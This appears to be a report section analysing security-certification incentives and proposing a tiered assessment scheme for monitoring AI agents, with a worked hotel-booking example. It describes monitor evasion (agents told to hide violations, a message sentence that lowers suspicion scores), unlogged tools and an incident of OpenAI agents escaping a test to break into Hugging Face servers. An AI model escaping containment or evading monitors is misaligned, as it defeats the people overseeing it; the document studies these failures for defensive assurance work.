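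Certification can help if it separates good cars from lemons. Suppose a certificate lets a seller charge $2,000 instead of $1,000, and an inspection costs $100. A good car passes as it is. A lemon would need $1,500 of repairs to pass, so its owner doesn't apply. Now suppose a second inspector passes any car for $300. A lemon's owner can make $700 by buying that certificate. If buyers can't tell the two inspectors' certificates apart, they will soon stop paying extra for either.

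Anderson and Fuloria conclude that a certificate must cost a vendor of good products less than it costs a vendor of bad ones. This isn't quite enough, because in the example good cars were still cheaper to certify than lemons after the second inspector arrived. The certificate must also cost the owner of a lemon more than it brings in.

Three features of security certification make this hard to achieve. First, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and they report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. Second, the relying party can't see the laboratory's work, so certificates from careful and careless laboratories look the same. Third, procurement rules reward the certificate itself. The US government created a market for evaluated systems when it required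 Orange Book certification for computers that handled information at more than one level of secrecy. But a purchasing officer who has to buy a certified product can comply by checking the certificate number, and gets no credit for finding a safer product that isn't certified.

Suppose a certificate would bring a vendor $2 million in government sales. A lenient laboratory charges $150,000 and asks for no changes. A strict one charges $200,000 and finds flaws that cost $300,000 to fix. The vendor keeps $1.85 million with the lenient laboratory and $1.5 million with the strict one, so the better product costs it $350,000. A penalty for selling a flawed product could make the strict laboratory more profitable, but if there is only a 10% chance that anyone will trace a later failure to the product, the penalty has to exceed $3.5 million.

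Even an honest laboratory can miss weaknesses, because vendors can also influence what it tests for. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time but did not mention "bumping", in which someone inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer until the lock turns. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open covertly with such techniques. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could handle fairly easily.

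### Choosing a country as well as a laboratory

Mutual recognition gives vendors more choice about where to be certified. The 2011 industry paper *Common Criteria* lists it among the programme's main benefits, because a vendor can sell in many countries after a single evaluation. At that time, 26 countries accepted certificates and 15 of those also issued them. A vendor could therefore apply in whichever of the 15 it expected to be quickest or most lenient, and the other governments would recognise the result. The paper also lists inconsistent results between laboratories as a common criticism.

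To prevent a race to the bottom, national authorities license the laboratories. Anderson and Fuloria doubt that this works, and give the example of the digital tachograph, which records a lorry driver's hours and speed. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that French proposals for the device were insecure. The French government then wrote a Protection Profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result rather than damage confidence in the whole system by challenging a laboratory it had licensed itself.

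In this case a government shopped for the evaluation, and the laboratory evaluated a profile, not a product. But any government would face a similar choice if it suspected that another country's scheme was too lenient. The EAL2 cap on worldwide recognition now reduces the problem, as do profiles with prescribed tests, which leave a laboratory less room to be lenient. A vendor may also have innocent reasons for going abroad, such as a shorter queue or a laboratory that knows its type of product. Anderson and Fuloria describe individual cases and do not estimate how often vendors choose a scheme because it is lenient.

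### The PIN terminals

The PIN terminal that researchers defeated with a paperclip was described earlier as certified, but it appears to have been the Ingenico i3300, which never received a Common Criteria certificate.

Shops use such terminals to read customers' bank cards and take their PINs. A criminal who captures both the PIN and the card details can copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw money from any cash machine that cannot read chips. The Protection Profile for these terminals therefore required them to detect or resist an added tapping device, and required that tampering with a single terminal cost at least $25,000.

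The i3300 had a compartment at the back where an attacker could hide a tapping device. Murdoch and colleagues explain that the attacker only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the terminal before the researchers published theirs.

The researchers could not find out which laboratory had examined the terminal, and were refused the certification report. Both should be public after a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran this arrangement and kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. It called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", while some vendors went further and called theirs "certified".

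GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, disclaimed responsibility because it had not certified the terminals. That was true, but GCHQ also did little to stop the banks and vendors from using the Common Criteria name. Anderson and Fuloria remark that a private company would have stopped such trademark infringement years earlier. Few shopkeepers or cardholders would have known that "evaluated" and "certified" meant different things.

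Cardholders relied on the terminals most but had no part in choosing or examining them. When a customer disputed a payment, banks often argued that "your PIN was used so you must have been negligent or complicit." They asked courts to treat certification as evidence for this claim, but frequently did not disclose the reports. Without a report, a court could not see the limits of the examination, and a customer's expert had little to analyze. Neither paper traces a particular customer's loss to the i3300, so it is unclear how much of the cost of its flaw customers bore.

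Anderson and Fuloria see this as an example of moral hazard, where people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. They note that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards and moved more of the liability to shops and customers. The timing fits their explanation, but fraud could have risen for other reasons, such as the growth of online shopping.

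### When a certificate changes nothing

A testable definition of "checkbox compliance" is that an organisation falls short of a requirement, obtains the certificate, and goes on behaving as before. This is more useful than applying the term to any certification the speaker considers pointless. The definition must include the shortfall because a vendor whose product already met the requirement would also pass without changing anything.

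In FIPS 140, a clear example would be an agency that buys a validated module and runs it outside its approved mode. The agency could show an auditor the certificate number while its data went through an algorithm the standard does not allow. Many modules can report which mode they are in, so an agency could easily count such cases, but nobody seems to have published a count. The evaluator's account mentioned earlier, of administrators who never see the setup guide, makes the problem believable but doesn't show how common it is.

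The best figures come from a different kind of certificate, TRUSTe's endorsement of websites as non-malicious. Ben Edelman studied the certified sites in 2006. According to Anderson and Fuloria, they were more than twice as likely as random sites to be malicious, for instance by trying to infect visitors with spyware. Apparently it was cheaper for a bad site to buy the certificate than to clean up. The comparison didn't follow individual sites over time, so it can't show that any of them failed to improve. TRUSTe's checks may also have been much weaker than a testing laboratory's.

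Oracle's experience shows how a certificate can help sales even if buyers misunderstand it. The company had several products evaluated under Common Criteria and advertised its products as "unbreakable". Other people soon found vulnerabilities in them, and the press coverage was bad. Senior staff still maintained that the campaign had been a huge sales success. The evaluations may have changed the products, but this suggests that sales gave Oracle little reason to care whether they had.

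### The case for the official process

The PIN terminal case also supports Common Criteria, because the banks' arrangement left out most of its safeguards. The banks kept the licensed laboratory but dropped the government review and the public documents that would have shown outsiders what the laboratory examined. They also hid the laboratory's name, which protected it from complaints that could have led to it losing its licence.

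The official process might also have missed the flaw. A government reviewer reads the laboratory's report, which would not have mentioned the paperclip attack if nobody at the laboratory had thought of it. The infringing terminals therefore show what happens to accountability when a scheme drops public reporting, but not how many flaws government review prevents.

Evaluation also goes beyond checkbox compliance when it leads vendors to fix flaws that laboratories find. In 2006, US officials reported two or three such fixes per product.

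The threat of losing a licence is harder to assess. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one. Perhaps the threat worked so well that no laboratory deserved to lose its licence, but the tachograph case suggests that governments were reluctant to revoke licences. Anderson and Fuloria thought the authorities should punish a laboratory from time to time to deter the others.

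The evidence is weak on both sides. The critics selected a handful of failures, mostly from before 2010. Ross Anderson co-wrote both papers, which rely on the same research into PIN terminals, so they aren't independent evidence. On the other side, the reports of fixes come from officials, laboratories and vendors with an interest in the programme. Nobody compared evaluated products with similar unevaluated ones.

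A scheme could get better evidence by testing its laboratories. With a vendor's help, it could plant ten flaws in a product, submit it to several laboratories without telling them about the flaws, and count how many each one found. Planting flaws in an agent monitoring product would be fairly easy, because the vendor could switch off log capture for one tool or disable an alert rule. The scheme could also assign laboratories at random for some products and check whether they found more flaws than laboratories chosen by vendors.

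### Who would ask for an assessment of agent monitoring

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, expects demand for AI audits from several sources. Large companies may want assurance before they buy, insurers may require an audit before covering a business that depends on AI, and investors may want to know what risks they are taking on. Regulation could also require audits. AVERI does not conduct audits, so it would not profit directly from them, although one of its funders is an insurance company that specialises in AI.

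How well these demands work will depend on whether the person asking for the certificate also bears the loss. This is why Anderson and Fuloria were more optimistic about certifying industrial control equipment. A power company that buys a faulty controller suffers the damage itself and has engineers who can judge a certificate, so it has strong reason to insist on a useful examination. Shell, for example, agreed to push for one private certifier's mark in its purchasing.

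A company that buys a monitor for its own coding agent is in a similar position. If the monitor misses a violation, the company may lose its source code or live service, so it will want an accurate miss rate, which it can check against its own records.

The incentives are worse when the operator shows a certificate to other people. Suppose an accounting firm has its monitoring system certified and uses the certificate to reassure clients whose tax records its agent handles. If the agent leaks the records, the clients suffer, and the firm can cite the certificate as evidence that it took proper care. The firm would benefit from an easy assessment, just as the banks benefited from the terminals' label. A law that treated certified monitoring as proof of proper supervision would make this worse. The EU tried something comparable for electronic signatures, by presuming that any signature made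 with a certified device was valid. Anderson and Fuloria say this made owners liable for signatures they might never have made, and people declined to buy the devices.

### Paying the assessor

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. Forbidding payment that depends on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways of paying for AI audits. The table applies these to agent monitoring and adds a likely weakness of each.

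| Who pays the assessor | Why it could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer | It loses money if it underestimates the risk | It has no stake in harm that the policy excludes |
| A regulator, from a shared fund | The assessor doesn't need the operator's goodwill to get more work | A small budget could create a long queue |
| Business customers in high-risk sectors | They suffer when the monitoring fails | Each may wait for another customer to pay |
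| The whole industry, through a levy | A separate body can choose the assessor | A body run by the industry may be lenient with its members |

Brundage and colleagues give particular attention to insurers and regulators, but they do not recommend a single model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. They wanted to see progress on this question by the end of 2026.

Suppose 1,000 operators spend a total of $500 million a year on agents. A 1% levy would raise $5 million, enough for ten full assessments at $500,000 each. That would cover only one operator in a hundred each year, so a levy of this size would suit random inspections better than certificates for everyone. Random inspections could still improve ordinary assessments, because an assessor who knew that someone might repeat the work would have a reason to do it properly.

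Governments can also create demand through their own purchasing. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public procurement, with stricter ones for areas such as health and defence. To avoid rewarding the certificate alone, a contract could set a minimum level of performance at the buyer's own site. For instance, the vendor could have to refund part of the price if the system misses more than 10% of planted violations of the types the certificate covers. The vendor would then have a reason to choose an assessor who finds problems before the customer does.

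### Keeping the assessor independent

Changing who pays would not remove every conflict of interest. Many experts on the leading AI models own shares in the companies that build them, and assessors need those companies' cooperation to get access to future models. Brundage and colleagues propose a set of rules to deal with such ties:

- A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.
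- Auditing firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and publish their conflicts of interest.
- People should wait for a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.
- Standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- No single client should provide a large share of an auditor's income.

Other professions often limit income from any one client to 10% or 15% of the total. An auditor that specialises in the leading AI companies would find that difficult. Six clients paying equal fees would each provide about 16.7% of its income, and to get each below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the limit may need to be higher. Assessors of agent monitoring should find the limit easier to meet, because many more companies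 operate agents than build leading models.

Long cooling-off periods also exclude people from an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature would have helped in the PIN terminal case, where nobody outside the banking industry could find out who had evaluated the terminals.

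Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to enforce such rules. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Anderson and Fuloria thought regulating certifiers was very likely to be a bad idea, but they were writing about industrial equipment, whose buyers bear the loss and can judge the work themselves. Their view is reasonable for a monitor sold to an expert operator. The accounting firm's clients have much less power and knowledge, so they would need somebody to check the assessor for them. Common Criteria authorities could already withdraw licences, so a new overseer should also publish how often it inspects assessors and what it does about bad work.

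### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors before most of these questions are settled. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 and agreed on dates on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. By then, the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, which are partly meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a large part of what an agent monitoring system does.

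The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. They aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date to finish their work.

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, whatever the auditor does afterward. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because each company has to choose its auditor at least a month before the minimum standards are due. If the companies write those standards themselves, they will have chosen their auditor and decided much of what the audit covers, as vendors did when they wrote their own Security Targets.

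Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Desai also warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not review them objectively. This could easily happen if a company hires its auditor in December and asks for help with the standards due in January.

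The commitments still go further than the banks' arrangement for PIN terminals, because they are public and have dates. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company which auditor it has hired. It would also be useful to ask what the auditor may examine, how much the company pays it, and whether it can publish findings the company dislikes.

### Who may talk to the evaluator

An assessor also depends on the company's employees, who know where to look. Contact with an outside evaluator can become contentious, as it did at OpenAI in October 2026. That July, the company had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

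In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers' letter added that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

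Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of what it believes the researchers did. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which the researchers said they feared.

Agreeing on clear terms before an assessment would protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues note that companies and AI evaluators usually negotiate their contracts individually and keep them confidential. For an assessment of agent monitoring, the contract could name the employees who may speak to the assessor without asking a manager, list the information that needs clearance first, and specify who settles a disagreement within, for example, two working days. The operator could give every reviewer a copy, so that a reviewer who knows that nobody reads the alerts between midnight and six can tell the assessor without guessing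 whether it is allowed.

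## A tiered scheme for agent monitoring, worked through

An assessor who is free to talk to a company's reviewers still needs a standard to judge their work against. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) quotes one participant who saw "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others said it was often unclear what to monitor.

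Rao and colleagues describe such problems but set no requirements. Two would affect any tiered scheme: the right measurements depend on what the AI system does, and a company can rarely expand human review as fast as it expands its use of AI.

### What existing proposals grade

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how confident an auditor can be about a whole AI company.

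| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they could miss | When it could be ready (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system from outside for a few weeks or months, and read selected documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps in policies | Anything the company conceals, and differences between documents and practice | Already possible |
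| 2 | Repeat some of the company's own tests, sample its logs and interview staff over several months | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Examine any model, process or decision over several years, with automated checks for changes | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
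| 4 | Inspect hardware, make unannounced visits and use several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Monitoring in the upper levels mostly means auditors monitoring the company, rather than the company monitoring its agents. Agent monitoring would be one of many practices the auditors examine and would have no level of its own. A scheme for agent monitoring could still follow this one in stating what each level might miss. Auditors assume that their monitoring works at the third level, while a team tries to defeat it at the fourth.

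*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. It rates 40 capabilities and separately records how strong the evidence for each one is, from documentation to independent testing. One capability, "Runs monitored", covers whether each run produces enough signals for someone to notice unexpected behaviour in time to act. But it counts only when it raises the score, so lacking it doesn't lower an agent's score.

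Naik and colleagues also checked whether their levels were repeatable, which few such proposals do. They had AI models grade 30 public agents from their code and documentation. The models gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level when they graded the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 when they saw a different selection of evidence. A monitoring scheme therefore has to specify which evidence assessors examine, or two honest assessors could award different tiers to the same system.

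*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), still a working draft in September 2026, is the proposal that comes closest to grading monitoring. It describes one agent at one institution along four axes: how much the agent does without approval, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls surround it. An axis is at Level 1 if the institution only asserts that its description is true, Level 2 if the institution has tested it, and Level 3 if a qualified outsider ran the tests. The lowest axis sets the overall level. The controls axis covers logging, approval steps and ways to interrupt the agent, along with unrelated measures such as encryption, so an assessor would test the monitoring but would not report a separate result for it.

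Hsu and colleagues' Profile treats human review more carefully than the other proposals do. The institution inserts harmless but incorrect proposals into the reviewers' queue, counts how many they catch, and blocks any that they miss before they take effect. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the Profile classes the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is already in commercial use. Its owner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, accredited auditors assess a vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

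The website myctrl.tools reproduces individual controls from the standard, and its copies from April 2026 suggest that monitoring was not central. The control *Log model activity* was mandatory, but the typical evidence was a screenshot of the logging code or settings, and measures to reveal missing entries were supplemental. *Flag high risk outputs*, which covered alerts for human review, was optional, so a vendor could apparently have met that version of the standard without sending anyone an alert. AIUC issued a new version in July 2026, which may be stricter.

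Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. He is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC also helps companies fix gaps during the assessment. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent failed. This risk gives AIUC an incentive to test properly that Common Criteria laboratories lacked, at least for losses its policies cover.

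The R-BED framework, by Srivastava, rates how well a control works on one scale and how independent the source of the evidence is on another. A control can be merely present, well designed, measured in tests or independently verified. Human approval counts only after someone has measured how well reviewers catch planted errors at a realistic workload.

### Three tiers

Naik et al. and Hsu et al. both cite EALs as a precedent for separating a claim from the strength of the evidence for it. The tiers below likewise grade only the evidence. The scheme is original to this report and untested. The numbers of cases and days in each tier are judgements that a pilot would need to check.

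| | Tier 1: monitor tested | Tier 2: system tested | Tier 3: system attacked | Finding behind this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim allowed | The monitor flags a stated share of recorded violations of listed types | At one site, the system stops a stated share of planted violations in time | The same, plus a separate result for an agent that tries to hide its violations | Windows 2000's certificate assumed friendly users |
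| Boundary | The monitor, with stated assumptions about everything else | All five stages, from log capture to intervention | The same, plus outside services the monitor depends on | The USB sticks' certificates left out the login program |
| Documents | Violation types; the monitor's version, instructions and threshold | Also a list of every tool, who writes each record, and reviewers' hours | Also source code, past incidents and the monitor's scores | A router can claim twelve cipher suites and support nine, so every document needs a matching test |
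| Behavioural tests | 300 independent recordings of each violation type from at least two sources, and 10,000 harmless ones | Also 100 planted violations, and a comparison of the log with records the agent does not write | Also 300 recordings per type from agents told to avoid detection | One monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on how researchers generated the violations |
| Search for unlisted flaws | Published ways to fool the monitor's model | Also ten days looking for actions that avoid the log | Also 30 days by an outside team that chooses its own targets | The EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations |
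| Assessor | The vendor chooses the laboratory, but the scheme supplies the recordings | The operator chooses the assessor, and the scheme repeats some of the work | The scheme chooses and pays the assessor, using an industry levy | Strict laboratories complained of losing business |
| New tests needed | When the monitor or the agent's model changes | Also when the tools, reviewers or number of alerts change | Also when someone publishes a new way past the monitor | Known flaws rarely ended a Common Criteria certificate early |
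| Expiry | After one year | After two years, if monthly planting continues | After two years, but the attack results lapse after one | FIPS 140's end dates apply without anyone having to admit a problem |

A system gets the lowest tier it reaches in any row, as in Hsu and colleagues' rule. A vendor can use one Tier 1 certificate for all its customers, while a Tier 2 or Tier 3 certificate belongs to a single operator. An operator's own description of its system earns no tier, because people easily mistake a weaker label for certification, as they did with the British banks' PIN terminals.

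The log comparison in Tier 2 uses records of the agent's actions. AIUC recommends the same, because a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. The monitor can still read that reasoning if tests show that this helps it flag violations.

### 1,089 alerts a week

Suppose a hotel-booking company has an agent that answers guests, changes their bookings and issues refunds of up to $200. The agent handles 100,000 sessions a week and breaks a rule in 0.1% of them. The monitor flags 90% of the sessions with a violation and 1% of the others.

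| Sessions | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 90 |
| Without a violation | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are real. In general, if *v* is the share of sessions with a violation, *f* the share of those that the monitor flags and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

vf / (vf + (1 − v)a) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.083.

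If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, reading every alert takes 91 hours a week, or about an hour for each real violation. Three reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on alerts could almost keep up. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 91 |
| The monitor flags 95% of violations | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 91 |
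| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 90 | 500 | 15.3% | 49 |
| Violations become ten times rarer | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 |

If the company's agent breaks rules a tenth as often, the reviewers will still have nearly as much to read, but more than 99% of it will be false alarms. They may then start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

### What each tier would find

The company and the following results are invented. In Tier 1, the laboratory replays 1,500 violations and the monitor flags 1,350, which confirms the vendor's claimed detection rate of 90%. But the rate varies widely by type of violation.

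| Violation | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Issuing a refund above the limit | 99% |
| Opening another guest's booking | 97% |
| Sending card details in a message | 96% |
| Changing its own permissions | 94% |
| Spreading a violation over many steps, such as several small refunds instead of one large one | 64% |

The average is 90% only because the laboratory tested equal numbers of each type. If half of the agent's real violations were of the last type, the monitor would flag about 80%.

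Tier 1 also lets the company plan its staffing. With 10,000 harmless recordings, the laboratory can measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, which implies a workload of 74 to 107 hours a week. With 1,000 recordings, the range would be roughly 40 to 140 hours, too wide for the company to know how many people to hire.

In Tier 2, the assessor plants ten violations a week for ten weeks. Reading random sessions to find missed violations wouldn't work, because the 98,911 sessions that the monitor doesn't flag each week contain only 10 violations. A reader would need more than 800 hours on average to find each one.

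Of the 100 planted violations, the company stops 49:

- Four never reach the monitor. They involve a new tool for sending text messages, which writes no log. The assessor finds the gap by comparing the log with the phone company's delivery records.
- The monitor misses 10.
- Nobody reads the alerts for 29. The company has only two reviewers, who can read 720 alerts a week. Every Friday they close the rest unread.
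- Reviewers read the alerts for three more but dismiss them as false.
- Staff recognise the last five but act too late.

A third reviewer would bring the capacity to 1,080 alerts a week, enough to read nearly all of them. If the reviewers stayed as accurate and as quick, the company would stop about 73% of violations. With only two reviewers, improving the monitor until it flagged 95% of violations would raise the share stopped from 49% to about 51%, because most of the additional alerts would join the same overloaded queue. The company could also read the alerts with the highest suspicion scores first, although subtle violations would probably end up last in the queue.

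Srivastava's formula for expected loss can show whether the third reviewer is worth hiring. It multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls, and then by the average size of the harm. If each violation the company fails to stop costs $300 on average, the weekly loss is

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.51 × $300 = $15,300.

With a third reviewer, 0.51 becomes 0.27 and the loss falls to $8,100. The company would save $7,200 a week, far more than a reviewer's pay. An average like this is a poor guide to rare disasters, and Srivastava wants a separate assessment of severe but plausible scenarios.

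Tier 2 also gives the assessor access to guests' bookings. Participants in the NIST workshops were concerned that monitoring could infringe privacy, and an assessment lets one more party read the records. The assessor could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and viewing records with the names masked.

In Tier 3, a laboratory tells copies of the agent to break the rules without getting caught, and the monitor flags 55% of their violations instead of 90%. If the agent behaved this way in ordinary work, weekly alerts would fall only from 1,089 to 1,054. The count could easily vary that much by chance, so a manager watching it would not notice that the monitor was missing 45 violations a week instead of 10. The outside team also discovers that a guest can lower the monitor's suspicion score by adding a certain sentence to a message.

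Whether the company needs Tier 3 depends on what its agent can do. If the agent could only issue refunds, the company might reasonably stop at Tier 2. The company has a better reason to pay for Tier 3 when the agent can open thousands of guests' card details and passport scans.

### The certificate

The company's Tier 2 certificate might read:

> This system is certified at Tier 2. It stopped 49 of 100 planted violations within 24 hours. The certificate covers the monitoring of the company's booking agent under version 7 of its agent rules. The assessor planted 20 violations of each of five types between 1 March and 9 May 2027. The system stopped 12 refunds above the limit, 11 attempts to open another guest's booking, 9 messages containing card details, 11 changes to the agent's permissions and 6 violations spread over many steps. Before the tests, the assessor defined "stopped" to mean that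 staff paused the agent and, where possible, reversed its action. For violations like these, the true rate is probably between 39% and 59%. Of the 51 it did not stop, 4 did not reach the monitor, the monitor missed 10, reviewers did not read 29 alerts and wrongly dismissed 3, and staff acted too late on 5. In a separate replay, the monitor flagged 90% of 1,500 recorded violations, including 64% of those spread over many steps, and 1% of 10,000 harmless sessions. The agent can send text messages that the log does not record, and nobody tested whether the system would catch an agent that tries to hide its violations. The assessor, whom the operator chose and paid, checked the log against payment, email and text-message records kept by other companies. The scheme repeated ten of the planted cases. The replay results lapse if the operator changes the agent's model or the monitor's model or instructions.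 The whole certificate lapses if the operator gives the agent another tool that writes no log, or provides less than 60 hours of review a week. Otherwise it expires on 30 June 2029.

This text has everything Zhao requires for a checkable claim, including a decision rule fixed in advance. A guest would probably read only the first line, but a corporate travel department could use the rest to ask whether the company has hired a third reviewer.

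### Objections to the scheme

The United States replaced EALs with a single standard for each type of product, and a single standard might suit agent monitoring too. Buyers could compare systems easily, and vendors could not choose the easiest tier. But it is hard to decide how strict that standard should be. At 20 planted violations a month, a small company would need five months to meet the Tier 2 requirement. It could manage Tier 1, but Tier 1 would not have revealed that the hotel company's reviewers closed a third of their alerts unread. Those are reasons to keep tiers, but products with higher EALs did not have noticeably fewer recorded flaws, and nobody can yet promise that Tier 2 systems will do better than Tier 1 systems. Large buyers might also ask only for Tier 1, which would then become the single standard in practice. It might be wiser to begin with Tier 2 for one kind of agent,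 and add the other tiers if the results show a need.

Buyers may also look only at the number. Naik and colleagues anticipate this with a rule that "a bare stripe count is not a result" and require assessors to report a range and the strength of the evidence with every level. The hotel company's certificate has the tier and the result in its first line, and the scheme could forbid advertisements that quote one without the other. Someone would have to enforce that rule, and GCHQ did little to enforce proper use of the Common Criteria name when British banks borrowed it.

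A harder problem is that the results could embarrass companies that volunteer for assessment. The hotel company would have to publish its 49%, while a rival with no certificate could say that it watches its agents closely. Buyers would have reason to suspect the rival only once they expected every operator to have a certificate. Until then, the scheme might attract mainly operators who already know they will do well. The scheme could let a company fix its problems before publication, as Common Criteria laboratories do, but relying parties would then never learn how the system performed before anyone was checking.

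The next objection is that vendors will tune their monitors to any published test. Some tuning helps customers, as when a vendor sees "several small refunds instead of one large one" on the list of violations and improves its monitor to catch them. The scheme would therefore publish the types of violation and keep the recordings secret, much as Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. But a monitor has to read a recording to judge it, so if the monitor runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives all 1,500 violations during the first test and can train on them before the second. The laboratory would have to use each recording only once or run the monitor on its own computers, which is impossible when the underlying model belongs to another company that won't release it.

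A laboratory could at least detect such tuning by mixing old recordings with new ones. If a monitor flagged 97% of the old violations and 85% of new ones of the same types, the certificate should report 85%. But making new recordings for every test would be expensive, and Tier 1 is meant to be the low-cost tier.

The last objection is more fundamental, because violations are less well defined than the outputs of an encryption algorithm. People can disagree about whether an agent obeyed the rule "disclose no identifying information", and Zhao lists such rules among the things that records alone cannot settle. Zhao narrows the claim until records can settle it. For example, "a person approves every external email" becomes the claim that every external email with an attachment in a single month matches a permission naming the recipient and the file. One properly recorded exception contradicts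 the claim. If there is no such exception but a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than a pass.

The laboratory could apply similar discipline to its recordings by having two people label each one independently and using only those they agree on. But this would remove many of the hardest cases. Suppose the labellers disagree about 15% of the violations, and the monitor flags 90% of the clear ones but 60% of the disputed ones. It then flags 85.5% of all violations, while the certificate shows 90%. The laboratory should report the disputed cases separately, although it cannot say for certain that all of them are violations. Narrowing the claim also excludes cases. Zhao's example claim would not cover an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email instead of attaching it.
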